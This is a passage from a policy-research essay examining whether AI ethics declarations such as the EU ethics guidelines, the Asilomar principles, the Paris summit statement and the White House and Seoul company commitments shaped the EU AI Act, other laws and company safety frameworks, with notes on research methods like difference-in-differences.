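| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Representative training data | Article 10 | Yes | Article 10 (checks for bias) and Article 16 (accessibility) | Diverse development teams and public participation in design |
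| Societal and environmental well-being | Not on the list | Voluntary codes | Yes | None | All of it |
| Accountability | Record-keeping, in part | Article 17 | No | Article 17 (quality management, with named responsibilities) | Named in recital 27 without an explanation |

The AI Act kept at least part of every requirement in the Guidelines but dropped parts of some. The Guidelines called for transparency about AI business models and asked developers to consider future generations and other living beings. Recital 27 mentions none of these, and no duty for high-risk systems covers them.

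The Guidelines recommended assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights before it is developed. The Commission left this out of its proposal, but Parliament added a version in 2023. The final Act requires public bodies and some companies, such as banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness, to carry out an assessment before first use. Data-protection law already required a similar assessment for risky uses of personal data, so the Guidelines may not have been Parliament's source.

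### Existing law as a rival source

The Guidelines probably changed very little on privacy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, already made privacy, transparency and accountability binding for anyone who handled personal data. In the White Paper, the Commission left privacy to the GDPR and the parallel rules for police.

Human oversight is a better case. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention, but only in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Article 14 of the AI Act is broader, requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor and stop them, whether or not the systems handle personal data.

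Product-safety law is the strongest rival to the Guidelines as a source for the AI Act. Under EU rules for goods such as toys and medical devices, manufacturers must check a product against legal requirements before selling it, and the Act applies the same approach to software. The Guidelines contain nothing like this procedure. In a report on safety and liability published with the White Paper, the Commission also concluded that product law might need rules on human oversight, faulty data and opaque algorithms. All three are on the White Paper's list, and officials reached them by asking where product law fell short.

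However, the safety report does not refute the claim, because the Commission published it ten months after the Guidelines and could have taken its subjects from them. A similar report from before April 2019 would be much stronger evidence that the duties would have existed without the Guidelines. Most plausibly, product-safety law provided the form of the duties, and the Guidelines helped determine their subjects.

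The OECD principles of May 2019 are another possible source. Cole (2024), in *AI Regulation and Governance on a Global Scale*, lists five:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- human-centred values and fairness;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

Even without the Guidelines, the drafters could have found most of their subjects in the OECD principles. The two texts are not independent either, since the Commission wrote in the White Paper that the EU was closely involved in developing the OECD principles. But human oversight is not one of the OECD's headings, and it comes first in the Guidelines. Of all the duties in the table, the case for the Guidelines as the source is therefore strongest for human oversight, followed by traceability, which the pilot also identified as a gap.

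A political promise and concern about differing national rules would probably have led the EU to pass an AI law even without the Guidelines, though perhaps one with fewer duties. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, before becoming Commission president, and the White Paper refers to that promise. It also mentions national plans, including a German ethics commission's proposal for five levels of risk, and warns that separate national rules would divide the European market.

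### Lobbying

Companies could have influenced the law at two points. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that many of the experts who advised the EU had extensive funding ties to large technology companies. If those ties affected the Guidelines, companies influenced the Act partly through them, and crediting the Guidelines would hide the companies' role. Companies also lobbied on the bill itself.

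To tell whether companies influenced the Act through the Guidelines or by lobbying on the Act itself, a researcher would compare the December 2018 draft of the Guidelines with the final version, then look for the same changes in successive drafts of the Act. If a softened phrase that companies had requested in 2019 reappeared in the 2021 draft of the Act, that would point to influence through the Guidelines. If companies first requested the change during the legislative negotiations, that would point to direct lobbying.

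### Which claims survive legal drafting

Societal and environmental well-being is the only one of the seven requirements that led to no duty for high-risk systems. One explanation is that lawyers remove whatever they can't enforce. Lake (2026) tested this idea in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, using responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation on the White Paper.

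Lake analyzed 326 of 440 position papers, excluding those that were too short or not in English. Keyword rules assigned sentences to themes such as fundamental rights, innovation or regulatory design. Lake grouped papers with similar emphases into six clusters and measured how closely each cluster resembled the White Paper and then the final Act. From the first document to the second, similarity to the text fell least for clusters that wrote about standards, oversight and regulatory design, more for rights-oriented papers, and most for innovation- and industry-oriented papers. About 70% of the papers in the industry cluster came from companies and business associations, so money and staff did not keep their themes in the text.

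Lake concludes that legal drafting filters out claims that can't become enforceable obligations, whoever makes them. Rights survived where they could be written as a ban or a procedure, and broad ethical language became less prominent. Lake also states that the study measures correspondence and can't establish cause.

The measurements have weaknesses too. The rule for the theme that grew most matches the words "governance", "regulation" and "regulatory", and the AI Act is called "this Regulation" throughout its own text. Unless Lake's cleaning step removed that phrase, some of the growth comes from the law's name. The thesis also gives conflicting figures for how much text the rules captured. The main discussion reports about 9% of sentences, but an appendix reports nearly half in a typical paper. Lake writes that the pattern was already present in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the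 study compared only the White Paper and the final Act, so it remains unclear whether the filtering happened while officials were drafting or during the political negotiations.

The history of the seven requirements is a separate check on the idea, with mixed results. Accessibility for disabled people fits the idea well. The 2021 proposal left it to voluntary codes, but the final Act makes it a duty for high-risk systems by referring to two existing EU directives on accessibility, which already specified exactly what a company would have to do.

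Environmental protection fits less well. In Parltrack's *68 Amendments of Margrete AUKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a member of the European Parliament proposes treating greenhouse gas emissions as a reason to classify a system as high-risk. (The amendment changes recital 27 of the 2021 proposal, which differs from recital 27 of the final Act.) Parltrack (2022) also records a January 2022 proposal from Parliament's environment committee to let member states add requirements to protect the climate and biodiversity. The final Act still defines high risk by harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

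A regulator might struggle to decide how much climate harm one system causes, but electricity use is easy to measure. Parliament's 2023 text included a rule that high-risk systems should record their energy use. The negotiators dropped it, though the final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the energy their models consume. Filtering out unenforceable proposals can't explain this decision, so it can't be the whole explanation for what the Act left out. Cost or political priorities must have played a part.

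### Standards and the 2026 amendment

Even the requirements that became duties are fairly general. Article 14 calls for effective oversight but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023) explains that the Commission asked for standards covering the Act's provisions on high-risk systems, and that a joint committee of two European standards organisations is writing them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), based on interviews with more than ten people active in this work, argues that experts from technology companies dominate the process and that civil-society groups lack the numbers and money to compete. The organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its account is partisan, but its interviews cover meetings that leave few public records.

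The Guidelines could still have some influence at this stage, because recital 27 encourages standards bodies to take the seven principles into account. Gamerdinger and Willers found in *Solving AI ethics?* that the expert group's work had already led to a series of negotiations among specialists in particular sectors, who tried to turn the principles into usable guidance. Researchers could therefore trace the Guidelines' influence on the standards as well as the Act.

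In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which mainly delayed the duties in the table. High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit were due to comply from August 2, 2026, but now have until December 2, 2027. AI in products such as medical devices was due to comply a year after the first group, but now has until August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed the delay largely because the standards were late.

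As of December 2026, companies are not legally required to comply with Articles 9 to 17 of the Act, which include the duty of human oversight. Researchers can trace wording and subjects from the Guidelines into these articles, but they can't yet observe whether the articles change how companies build high-risk systems.

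## Comparison groups, and declarations that left little trace

The OECD's definition and the EU's ethics guidelines attract researchers partly because laws followed them. Declarations that legislators ignored get much less attention. Studying only the successes can show how a declaration influenced a law, but not how often this happens.

### Selection on the outcome

Social scientists call this problem selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because of how they turned out. Suppose governments issued declarations on 100 policy problems and none on another 100, and within ten years legislatures passed laws on 30 of the first 100. A researcher who collects the famous cases will find 30 laws that each followed a declaration on the same subject, and many of the laws' drafters will mention it.

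Judging whether the declarations helped requires comparing these problems with ones that had no declaration. If legislatures also passed laws on 30 of those, declarations made no difference to whether a law passed. If they passed laws on only 10, declarations may be responsible for 20 of the 30 laws. The 30 cases where a law followed a declaration could look much the same either way.

The same mistake can lead to bad advice about how to write declarations. Suppose ministers signed 24 of the 30 declarations that were followed by a law and 56 of the 70 that were not. The share is 80% in both groups, so the signatures don't appear to have made a difference. Someone who looked only at the first group might conclude that a minister's signature helps.

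### Three ways to estimate the counterfactual

Researchers need a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without a declaration. Suppose they compare the twenty governments that signed the invented Lakeside Declaration with twenty similar governments that did not. The table shows how many in each group had a law requiring developers to report serious failures.

| | Five years before the declaration | Year of the declaration | Five years after |
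|---|---|---|---|
| 20 signatories | 1 (5%) | 4 (20%) | 10 (50%) |
| 20 non-signatories | 1 (5%) | 2 (10%) | 5 (25%) |

The simplest comparison, between signatories and non-signatories at the end of the five years, gives a difference of 25 percentage points. This probably overstates the declaration's effect, because governments tend to sign declarations they already agree with, and these signatories were ahead from the start. Comparing the signatories before and after the declaration gives a difference of 30 points, but that includes the effects of everything else that happened in those five years, such as accidents and elections.

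Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. It subtracts the change among non-signatories from the change among signatories:

effect = (S_after − S_before) − (N_after − N_before)

Here S is the share of signatories with the law and N is the share of non-signatories with it. The result is (50 − 20) − (25 − 10), or 15 percentage points. So three of the ten signatories with a reporting law would not have had one without the declaration.

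This estimate is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the declaration, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can't observe whether it holds, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the declaration. In this example, the share rose by 15 points among future signatories and by 5 points among the others in the five years before the declaration. If the signatories' share would have risen by 10 points more than the others' even without the declaration, the declaration added only 5 points, or one law.

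The estimate can also be too low, because non-signatories can copy a declaration too. If two of the three laws they passed afterward copied it, their share would have risen by only 5 points without the declaration, and the estimate would be 25 points instead of 15.

### Why AI is a hard case

Researchers who study voluntary pollution programmes can compare hundreds of firms that joined with hundreds that didn't. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and most of them have signed something. Those that haven't are likely to differ from the signers in size, country or products.

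With so few companies, even a large difference may be due to chance. Suppose 12 of 16 signatories publish a safety framework, but only 1 of 4 comparable non-signatories does, a gap of 50 percentage points. If those 13 companies would have published whether or not they signed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the signatories' favour about 10% of the time.

The White House commitments, President Biden's executive order, the Bletchley Declaration, the political agreement on the EU AI Act and the Seoul commitments all came between July 2023 and May 2024. A company that changed its policy in the summer of 2024 could have been responding to any of them.

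There are more governments than companies, but they are not all independent cases. Of the 58 countries that signed the Paris summit statement of February 2025, 27 are EU members and subject to the same AI Act. If the EU passes a law that matches the statement, counting each country separately would turn one decision into 27 successes.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The best precedent outside AI is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948 as a nonbinding text. *Getting to Rights* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Simmons, 2013) tested whether later national constitutions came to resemble it, using a database that records which of 74 rights each constitution contained when it was adopted. The Declaration contains 35 of these rights, while constitutions in force in 1948 had 18 on average.

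The nine constitutions written in 1947 contained an average of 17.6 rights, and the six written in 1949, after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was adopted, contained an average of 31. This is weak evidence that the declaration caused the increase, because it covers only 15 constitutions from different countries, and the Second World War may also have changed what people wanted from a constitution.

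The Declaration was addressed to every country, so there was no obvious control group of countries. The researchers compared rights instead, setting those in the Declaration against those its drafters had left out. Their model predicts how many of the 350 constitutions written after 1948 include each right:

log(expected number) = a + b₁ × share of constitutions with the right in 1948 + b₂ × age of the right + b₃ × (1 if in the Declaration, 0 if not)

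The estimate of e^b₃ is 1.53, so among rights that were equally old and equally common in 1948, those in the Declaration appeared in 53% more of the later constitutions.

The parallel-trends assumption is doubtful because the rights that ended up in the Declaration were already spreading faster than the others for most of the period before 1948. The model adjusts for how common and how old each right was, but not for how fast it was spreading, so part of the 53% may be an earlier trend continuing. The constitutions most similar to the Declaration were Haiti's of 1946 and Iceland's of 1944, which suggests that its drafters drew on ideas already current. Later constitutions may have drawn on the same ideas.

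Rare content is more convincing. In 1948 no constitution in force recognised a right to enjoy the benefits of science or to the free development of one's personality. The Declaration included both, and 10% and 22% of later constitutions have them. Neither right had an earlier trend to continue. (A binding UN covenant of 1966 also includes the right to benefit from science, so some drafters may have taken it from there.)

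The history of torture bans suggests that a declaration can have less effect than a treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibited torture, but only a minority of constitutions mentioned torture into the 1980s. After the UN Convention Against Torture of 1984, 137 of 166 new constitutions explicitly banned it, compared with 187 of 552 earlier ones. This comparison exaggerates the treaty's effect because many of the earlier constitutions were older than the Declaration.

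A citation search would have missed most of this influence. Elkins and colleagues found that only 43 of 655 constitutional systems refer to a specific international human-rights text, and 35 of those do so vaguely in the preamble.

*Imagining a World without the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (2022) uses a better comparison group, the proposals that the Declaration's drafters discarded. These came out of the same process in the same years, so if the postwar mood alone explained why the adopted rights spread, the discarded ones should have spread about as well. The study concludes that the Declaration significantly accelerated the adoption of a particular set of rights. The comparison is imperfect, though, because drafters may have dropped the proposals that governments liked least.

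Researchers could study AI principles in the same way, by comparing topics instead of signatories. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 major guidelines and found that 17 covered privacy, 17 covered accountability and only 2 covered whistleblower protection. If guidelines influence legislators, laws on the common topics should have spread faster since 2019 than laws on the rare ones. Privacy would be a poor test, because privacy law was spreading long before the guidelines.

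### How hard to look before concluding "none"

A failed search is evidence of absence only if the search would probably have found something. Suppose we think there is an even chance that at least one binding text cites a certain declaration. If a search with a 60% chance of detecting such a citation finds nothing, the probability that one exists falls to about 29%. With a 95% chance of detection, it falls to about 5%.

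Researchers can test a search on citations they already know about. A search of AI laws should find the EU AI Act's mention of the 2019 ethics guidelines in recital 27 and the Texas act's reference to NIST. If it misses either, it can't support a claim that nobody cites the Asilomar principles.

Drafters can borrow from a declaration without citing it, so a thorough search would also cover draft bills and committee reports, and look for distinctive wording and matching duties. Matching duties are the hardest to attribute to a declaration.

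### The Asilomar AI Principles

The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists research leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Facebook and Apple among the endorsers, and calls the principles the most widely adopted effort of their kind. The institute organised the principles, so it had a reason to describe them that way.

The clearest official trace of the Asilomar principles is a California Legislature resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). It quotes all 23 principles and expresses support for them as guiding values for AI development and related public policy. Its only requirement is that the Assembly's chief clerk send copies to the resolution's author. A text-reuse search would give the resolution a nearly perfect score, even though it codified none of the principles.

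Its sponsor, Assemblymember Kevin Kiley, seems to have intended it as a first step. Techwire's *Kiley* reports that he hoped to open a discussion about AI in the Legislature, which had considered the subject only narrowly. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors.

In 2023 legislators proposed a nearly identical resolution. *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the principles were not legally binding but could help legislators make policy. It lists four other AI bills from that year, including one for an inventory of the state's high-risk automated systems, but doesn't connect any of them to a particular principle. No organisation registered support or opposition, so lobbyists apparently did not expect the resolution to matter.

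Conflicting records of the 2023 resolution also show why researchers should check database entries. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) reports that the Assembly adopted it 74 to 0 and lists referral to a Senate committee as its last action. But AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) lists it as enacted on November 30, 2024. That was the last day of California's two-year legislative session, so AGORA may have recorded the end of the session as enactment.

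California's Legislature also endorsed the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in Senate Concurrent Resolution 17, adopted in August 2023. The resolution commits the Legislature to examining and implementing the Blueprint's principles. This commitment is more specific than the one in the Asilomar resolution, but it is not a law.

Some binding rules resemble the Asilomar principles but show no sign of having been borrowed from them. Under Principle 8, an autonomous system involved in judicial decisions should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. The EU AI Act treats certain uses of AI by courts as high-risk, so they must meet transparency and human oversight requirements. But the ethical charter on AI in courts that the Council of Europe adopted in 2018 is at least as likely a source.

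Principle 22 calls for strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves. In August 2026 members of the US House introduced a bill that would have NIST track self-improving AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill would not have NIST control these systems, and by 2026 legislators had many other reasons to worry about them.

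The Asilomar principles may also have influenced the AI Act indirectly. Floridi writes in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026) that the Act drew on principles from AI4People, a European project, and then on those of the EU's expert group. AI4People built its framework in 2018 by comparing six earlier sets of principles, including Asilomar's. A citation search starting from the Act would stop at the expert group's guidelines. However, Asilomar was only one of the six sources, and Floridi himself led AI4People and belonged to the expert group.

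The known official endorsements of the principles are nonbinding, and the known legal provisions that resemble the principles have other plausible sources. A researcher would need to search national laws in several languages before claiming that no statute cites the principles.

### The Paris statement

The statement from the Paris AI Action Summit lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry, and the UK government cited concerns about national security and "global governance", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

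The United States and the United Kingdom, which declined to sign, make a poor control group. Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* quotes a British spokesperson as saying that the government "agreed with much of" the text. The United Kingdom had also hosted the Bletchley summit, so its policy may resemble the statement even though it didn't sign. The United States differs from most signatories in so many ways that a gap between its laws and theirs would reveal little about the statement's effect.

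The statement also contains little that could be written into law. It lists priorities such as reducing digital divides and making AI sustainable, and it welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. A legislature would have to decide what these require of companies before it could turn them into legal duties. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the US think tank CSIS, notes that the Future of Life Institute found the text so vague that it urged countries not to sign. More relevant evidence of the statement's influence would be in conduct, such as whether the promised observatories exist and publish anything.

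The EU AI Act became law in 2024, too early for the statement to have influenced its original text. Any resemblance may instead reflect the Act's influence on the statement, which acknowledges the work of the EU, the OECD, UNESCO and others. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the statement as non-binding and records that member states discussed drafts at three meetings in January 2025. A researcher with those drafts could check which phrases came from EU governments. The EU's 2026 amendment to the Act is a better place to look for the statement's influence, because the EU, a signatory, adopted it after the summit.

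The Paris statement was also only 22 months old in December 2026. At the same point after the EU published its ethics guidelines, the Commission had not yet proposed the AI Act. So even if a complete search found no binding text citing the Paris statement, that would not show the statement had failed.

### Declarations on military AI

The main Paris statement covers only civil uses of AI, according to a note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). A separate government text on warfare calls for human oversight and restrictions on fully autonomous military systems. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign that text either, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*.

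The main AI laws would show almost no trace of military declarations, however influential, because the EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and the Council of Europe's convention on AI leaves out national defence. Researchers would have to search weapons treaties, procurement rules and military directives instead, and some of these are secret. A finding of no influence is therefore less credible for military AI declarations than for the Asilomar principles.

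Even when a policy matches a declaration, the policy may have come first. In January 2023 the US Defense Department revised its directive on autonomous weapons, which binds its own staff. The next month the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Any match between the two is better explained by the directive's influence on the declaration. A more useful test would be whether other signatories, especially those with no earlier policy, adopted directives afterwards.

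### The argument that declarations delay law

Some critics think declarations do harm. Hagendorff argues that when companies write their own ethical guidelines, they discourage binding law by suggesting to legislators that self-governance is enough. Hagendorff also asks whether guidelines affect decisions in AI development and answers, "No, most often not". The paper compares the guidelines' contents and discusses practice in the field, but doesn't test whether any legislature delayed a law because of them.

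Floridi extends the argument to governments. Floridi argues that declarations lose force when they multiply without enforcement, much as money loses value when a central bank prints it faster than the economy grows, and calls this normative inflation. The first declaration on a subject may create a consensus, but by the tenth or twentieth, companies and officials have learned that no enforcement follows. Meanwhile, campaigners spend their limited time drafting principles, and politicians can answer demands for regulation by pointing to the latest summit.

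Floridi does not condemn all soft law. Some of it is "iterative", meaning that it leads towards binding rules, as decades of nonbinding data-protection texts led to the GDPR. The rest is "substitutive" and takes the place of enforcement. There is a risk of circularity here. If we call a declaration iterative because a law followed and substitutive because none has, no evidence could count against the theory. Floridi therefore proposes four features that a reader can check in advance:

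- a sunset clause or review mechanism;
- a stated plan and timetable for a binding text;
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors;
- monitoring or reporting obligations.

A text with none of these is "almost certainly substitutive". Floridi puts the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations, the Seoul ministerial statement and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in this category, and treats the OECD principles as a partial exception. The company commitments from Seoul would do better on this test than the ministers' statement because they assigned tasks to named companies and set a deadline.

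The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a difficult case for the checklist. It has no review date, treaty timetable or monitoring system. The General Assembly did ask for work on a binding covenant to continue, but governments did not adopt one until 1966. If Elkins and colleagues are right, the Declaration had shaped constitutions long before then. That would mean a text that looks like a substitute for binding law can still have substantial effects, although the Declaration did not have to compete with dozens of similar texts.

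The timing also weakens one of Floridi's examples of harm, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully used averaged income data to claim debts from welfare recipients. The example is meant to show that people can suffer where a government has adopted AI ethics principles. But Australia published its principles in November 2019, the month the government stopped relying on income averaging alone, so they came too late to have given the victims a false sense of security.

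### The reply that declarations prepare the ground

Defenders of declarations accept that the direct effects are small. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI systems that cannot do what their makers claim, argues that international principles help people lobby governments, state legislators and companies. For example, under the OECD principles, AI systems should function appropriately, so campaigners can cite an agreed standard against a system that does not work. Kiley hopes the California resolution will help in the same way.

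Recent US state laws fit both sides' arguments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments through June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills on advanced AI failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Voluntary practice may have made these laws possible by showing that companies could comply, but it may also have limited them by giving legislators an easy alternative to stricter rules. Declarations could therefore help bring about a law and also weaken it, and a researcher who records only whether the law passed would miss the weakening.

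### Evidence that would tell them apart

The two arguments imply different timing for legislation. If declarations delay law, legislatures should introduce and pass fewer bills on a topic after a declaration than on comparable topics without one. If declarations help bring about law, legislatures should introduce and pass more, perhaps after several years. Researchers could test this using difference-in-differences with topics as the units, as long as they wait long enough to distinguish a delay from a slow start. Floridi accepts a version of this test, writing that evidence that successive declarations make binding agreements more likely would disprove the delay argument.

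Normative inflation also predicts that later declarations should have less effect than earlier ones. This is harder to test because the number of declarations has grown along with the abilities of AI systems and the number of incidents, both of which could affect legislation.

Hearings and lobbying records could show how people use declarations. Researchers could code each mention in committee testimony as a reason to legislate or a reason to wait, and note who made it. If company witnesses often cited their pledges against a bill, and legislators then repeated the argument when they withdrew or weakened the bill, that would be good evidence of delay. The company testimony alone would show only that companies wanted a delay. Researchers could also ask organisations how they divided their staff between drafting principles and working on bills, to test whether declarations use up campaigners'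 time.

Close votes would provide a cleaner comparison. A legislature that narrowly endorses principles is probably much like one that narrowly rejects them, so later differences in their laws would be easier to attribute to the endorsement. But endorsing principles has so few consequences for legislators that they rarely vote no. California's 2018 resolution passed with no votes against it in either house.

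## Whether company pledges change company policy

Researchers can compare a statute with a declaration line by line because both are public, but AI companies do most of their safety work in private, and outsiders mainly see what the companies choose to publish. The best evidence on the White House commitments of 2023 is a set of scores for what each signatory disclosed. The best evidence on the Seoul commitments of 2024 is the dates on which signatories published their safety frameworks.

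### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The study divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text. For example, the promise to protect unreleased model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

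A company received a point if it had published evidence, by the end of 2024, that it did what the excerpt describes. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own documents, not press reports or leaks. They collected the main documents by hand, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more on each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. Two researchers independently scored every pair and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree 50% of the time, so 75.6% is about halfway between chance and full agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the wording of the commitments. "Protecting children", for instance, could mean blocking abusive images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot.

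The average score was 52%, and no company met all 30 indicators.

| Score | Signed in July 2023 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| 80–83% | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google | |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta | |
| 43–53% | | IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce, Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection | Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | | Apple |

The paper's text gives no score for Salesforce, but the group averages imply 47%. The listed scores of some leading companies also seem slightly too high, since the six companies in the top two rows average 77% in the list but 74% in the paper. The difference is too small to change the order of the groups.

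Scores also varied widely between promises. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated content, 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and 17% on protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero on weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on weights, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them.

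### Why the scores do not measure change

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so a score of 17% does not mean that companies left their weights almost unprotected. Companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret from potential thieves, and only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, committed them to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that the promise on weights makes little sense for signatories that hardly develop models.

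Some scores are too generous. The watermarking promise covers only audio and images, and the nine companies that make no audio or image models received its four points largely by default. Without those 36 scores, the average falls from 52% to about 48%. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

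Even a complete record of what companies did would not show that the pledge made them do it. A company could earn points for things it was already doing, because the Perplexity search went back to the start of 2023, more than six months before the first company signed. The paper's references also include two Meta posts from 2022. In April 2023, before any company had signed, OpenAI announced its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws.

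To measure change, researchers would have to apply the same indicators to what each company had published by June 2023 and to similar companies that never signed, then calculate a difference-in-differences. Wang and colleagues made neither comparison. They recommend that future signatories publish progress reports, partly so that outsiders can learn whether the commitments changed what companies did.

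Indicators that depend on a dated event come closer to measuring change. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government by signing agreements in 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They had made the pledge in July 2023, before the institute existed, so its creation may have mattered more than the pledge.

### What the scores of Frontier Model Forum members could mean

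The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. They averaged 74%, while the other ten signatories averaged 39%. One possible reason is that the Forum improved its members' practices, for example by letting them compare safety methods.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Because of their membership, most of the six companies got the point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Membership may also have helped them get the point for sharing information with other companies. Together these two indicators account for at most 7 of the 35 percentage points.

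The rest probably has more to do with the kind of company that joins. Forum members build the most capable models, so the promises fit their business, and they can afford large safety teams. All six signed the commitments in the first round, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the first signatories scored higher because their existing practices already matched the promises. The only company in that round outside the Forum was Inflection, which scored 37%, the same as the weakest September signatories. This suggests that signing early was not enough for a high score, although Inflection is unusual because most of its staff had moved to Microsoft in March 2024.

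The Forum's origin raises the same problem. In July 2023 the companies promised to establish or join a forum for sharing safety information, and within a week Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum. They had probably planned it before they made the promise, because a week is very little time to set up an association.

### Who published a safety framework, and when

The Seoul commitments are easier to test because signatories promised to publish a specific document, a safety framework, by the next summit, held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows how the 20 companies that eventually signed had responded by December 2025.

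| Safety framework | Original signatories (May 2024) | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | |
| Published later in 2024 | Naver | Magic |
| Published around the February 2025 deadline | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI | Nvidia |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

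Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, so their compliance is not evidence that the pledge changed their policies. Seven of the other 13 original signatories later published one, six of them within days of the Paris summit. Without the pledge, companies in the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates would be unlikely to have all published the same kind of document at that time.

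Some companies may also have been preparing for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asks for similar documents. But the EU did not finish the code until July 2025, so the code does not explain why the frameworks appeared in February. A stronger objection is that the pledge changed only when the companies published them. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, so several of these companies would have had to write one anyway, perhaps a year later.

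The deadline had no visible effect on the companies that missed it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published frameworks in both its March and December 2025 editions. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six signatories had published nothing, and the commitments include no penalty for failing to publish.

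The later signatories are weaker evidence that pledges change company policy. The UK government added new names to its list on February 7, 2025, including Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Magic had published its policy in 2024, before it was a listed signatory.

All twelve on METR's list of companies with frameworks had signed the pledge. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers, did not sign and are not on the list. We would expect this if the pledge led companies to publish frameworks, but also if only companies willing to publish one agreed to sign.

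### Where the wording came from

If the pledge also shaped what the companies wrote, its language should appear in their later frameworks. Signatories to the Seoul text agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk, test whether a model is approaching them, and add safeguards. In extreme cases, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This scheme is older than the pledge. METR introduced it in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Google DeepMind's framework appeared four days before the Seoul text. It defines its "Critical Capability Levels" by the risk a model may pose "absent mitigation measures", and the Seoul text defines thresholds by the risks a model poses "unless adequately mitigated". Because the two appeared so close together, neither is likely to have copied the other, and both probably came out of the same discussions among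 companies, governments and groups such as METR.

Companies that wrote later frameworks seem to have borrowed mostly from competitors. METR's December edition quotes the passages in which nine companies define their thresholds. Amazon's term, "Critical Capability Thresholds", combines Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" with Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds". Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, the scale that OpenAI used in its first framework. Meta comes closest to the Seoul text, promising to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the risk "cannot be mitigated". But none of the nine passages uses "intolerable", the most distinctive word in the Seoul version.

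These are only a few phrases, and they are becoming standard vocabulary. The Frontier Model Forum also published a brief on the components of a safety framework, which Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, all members, could have used as a common source. Still, the evidence indicates that the pledge influenced whether and when companies published frameworks, while earlier frameworks supplied most of the content.

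### How much the frameworks contain

A company can meet the deadline with a document that commits it to very little. METR checked which of nine elements each framework contained in December 2025. The table shows how many elements each company's framework contained.

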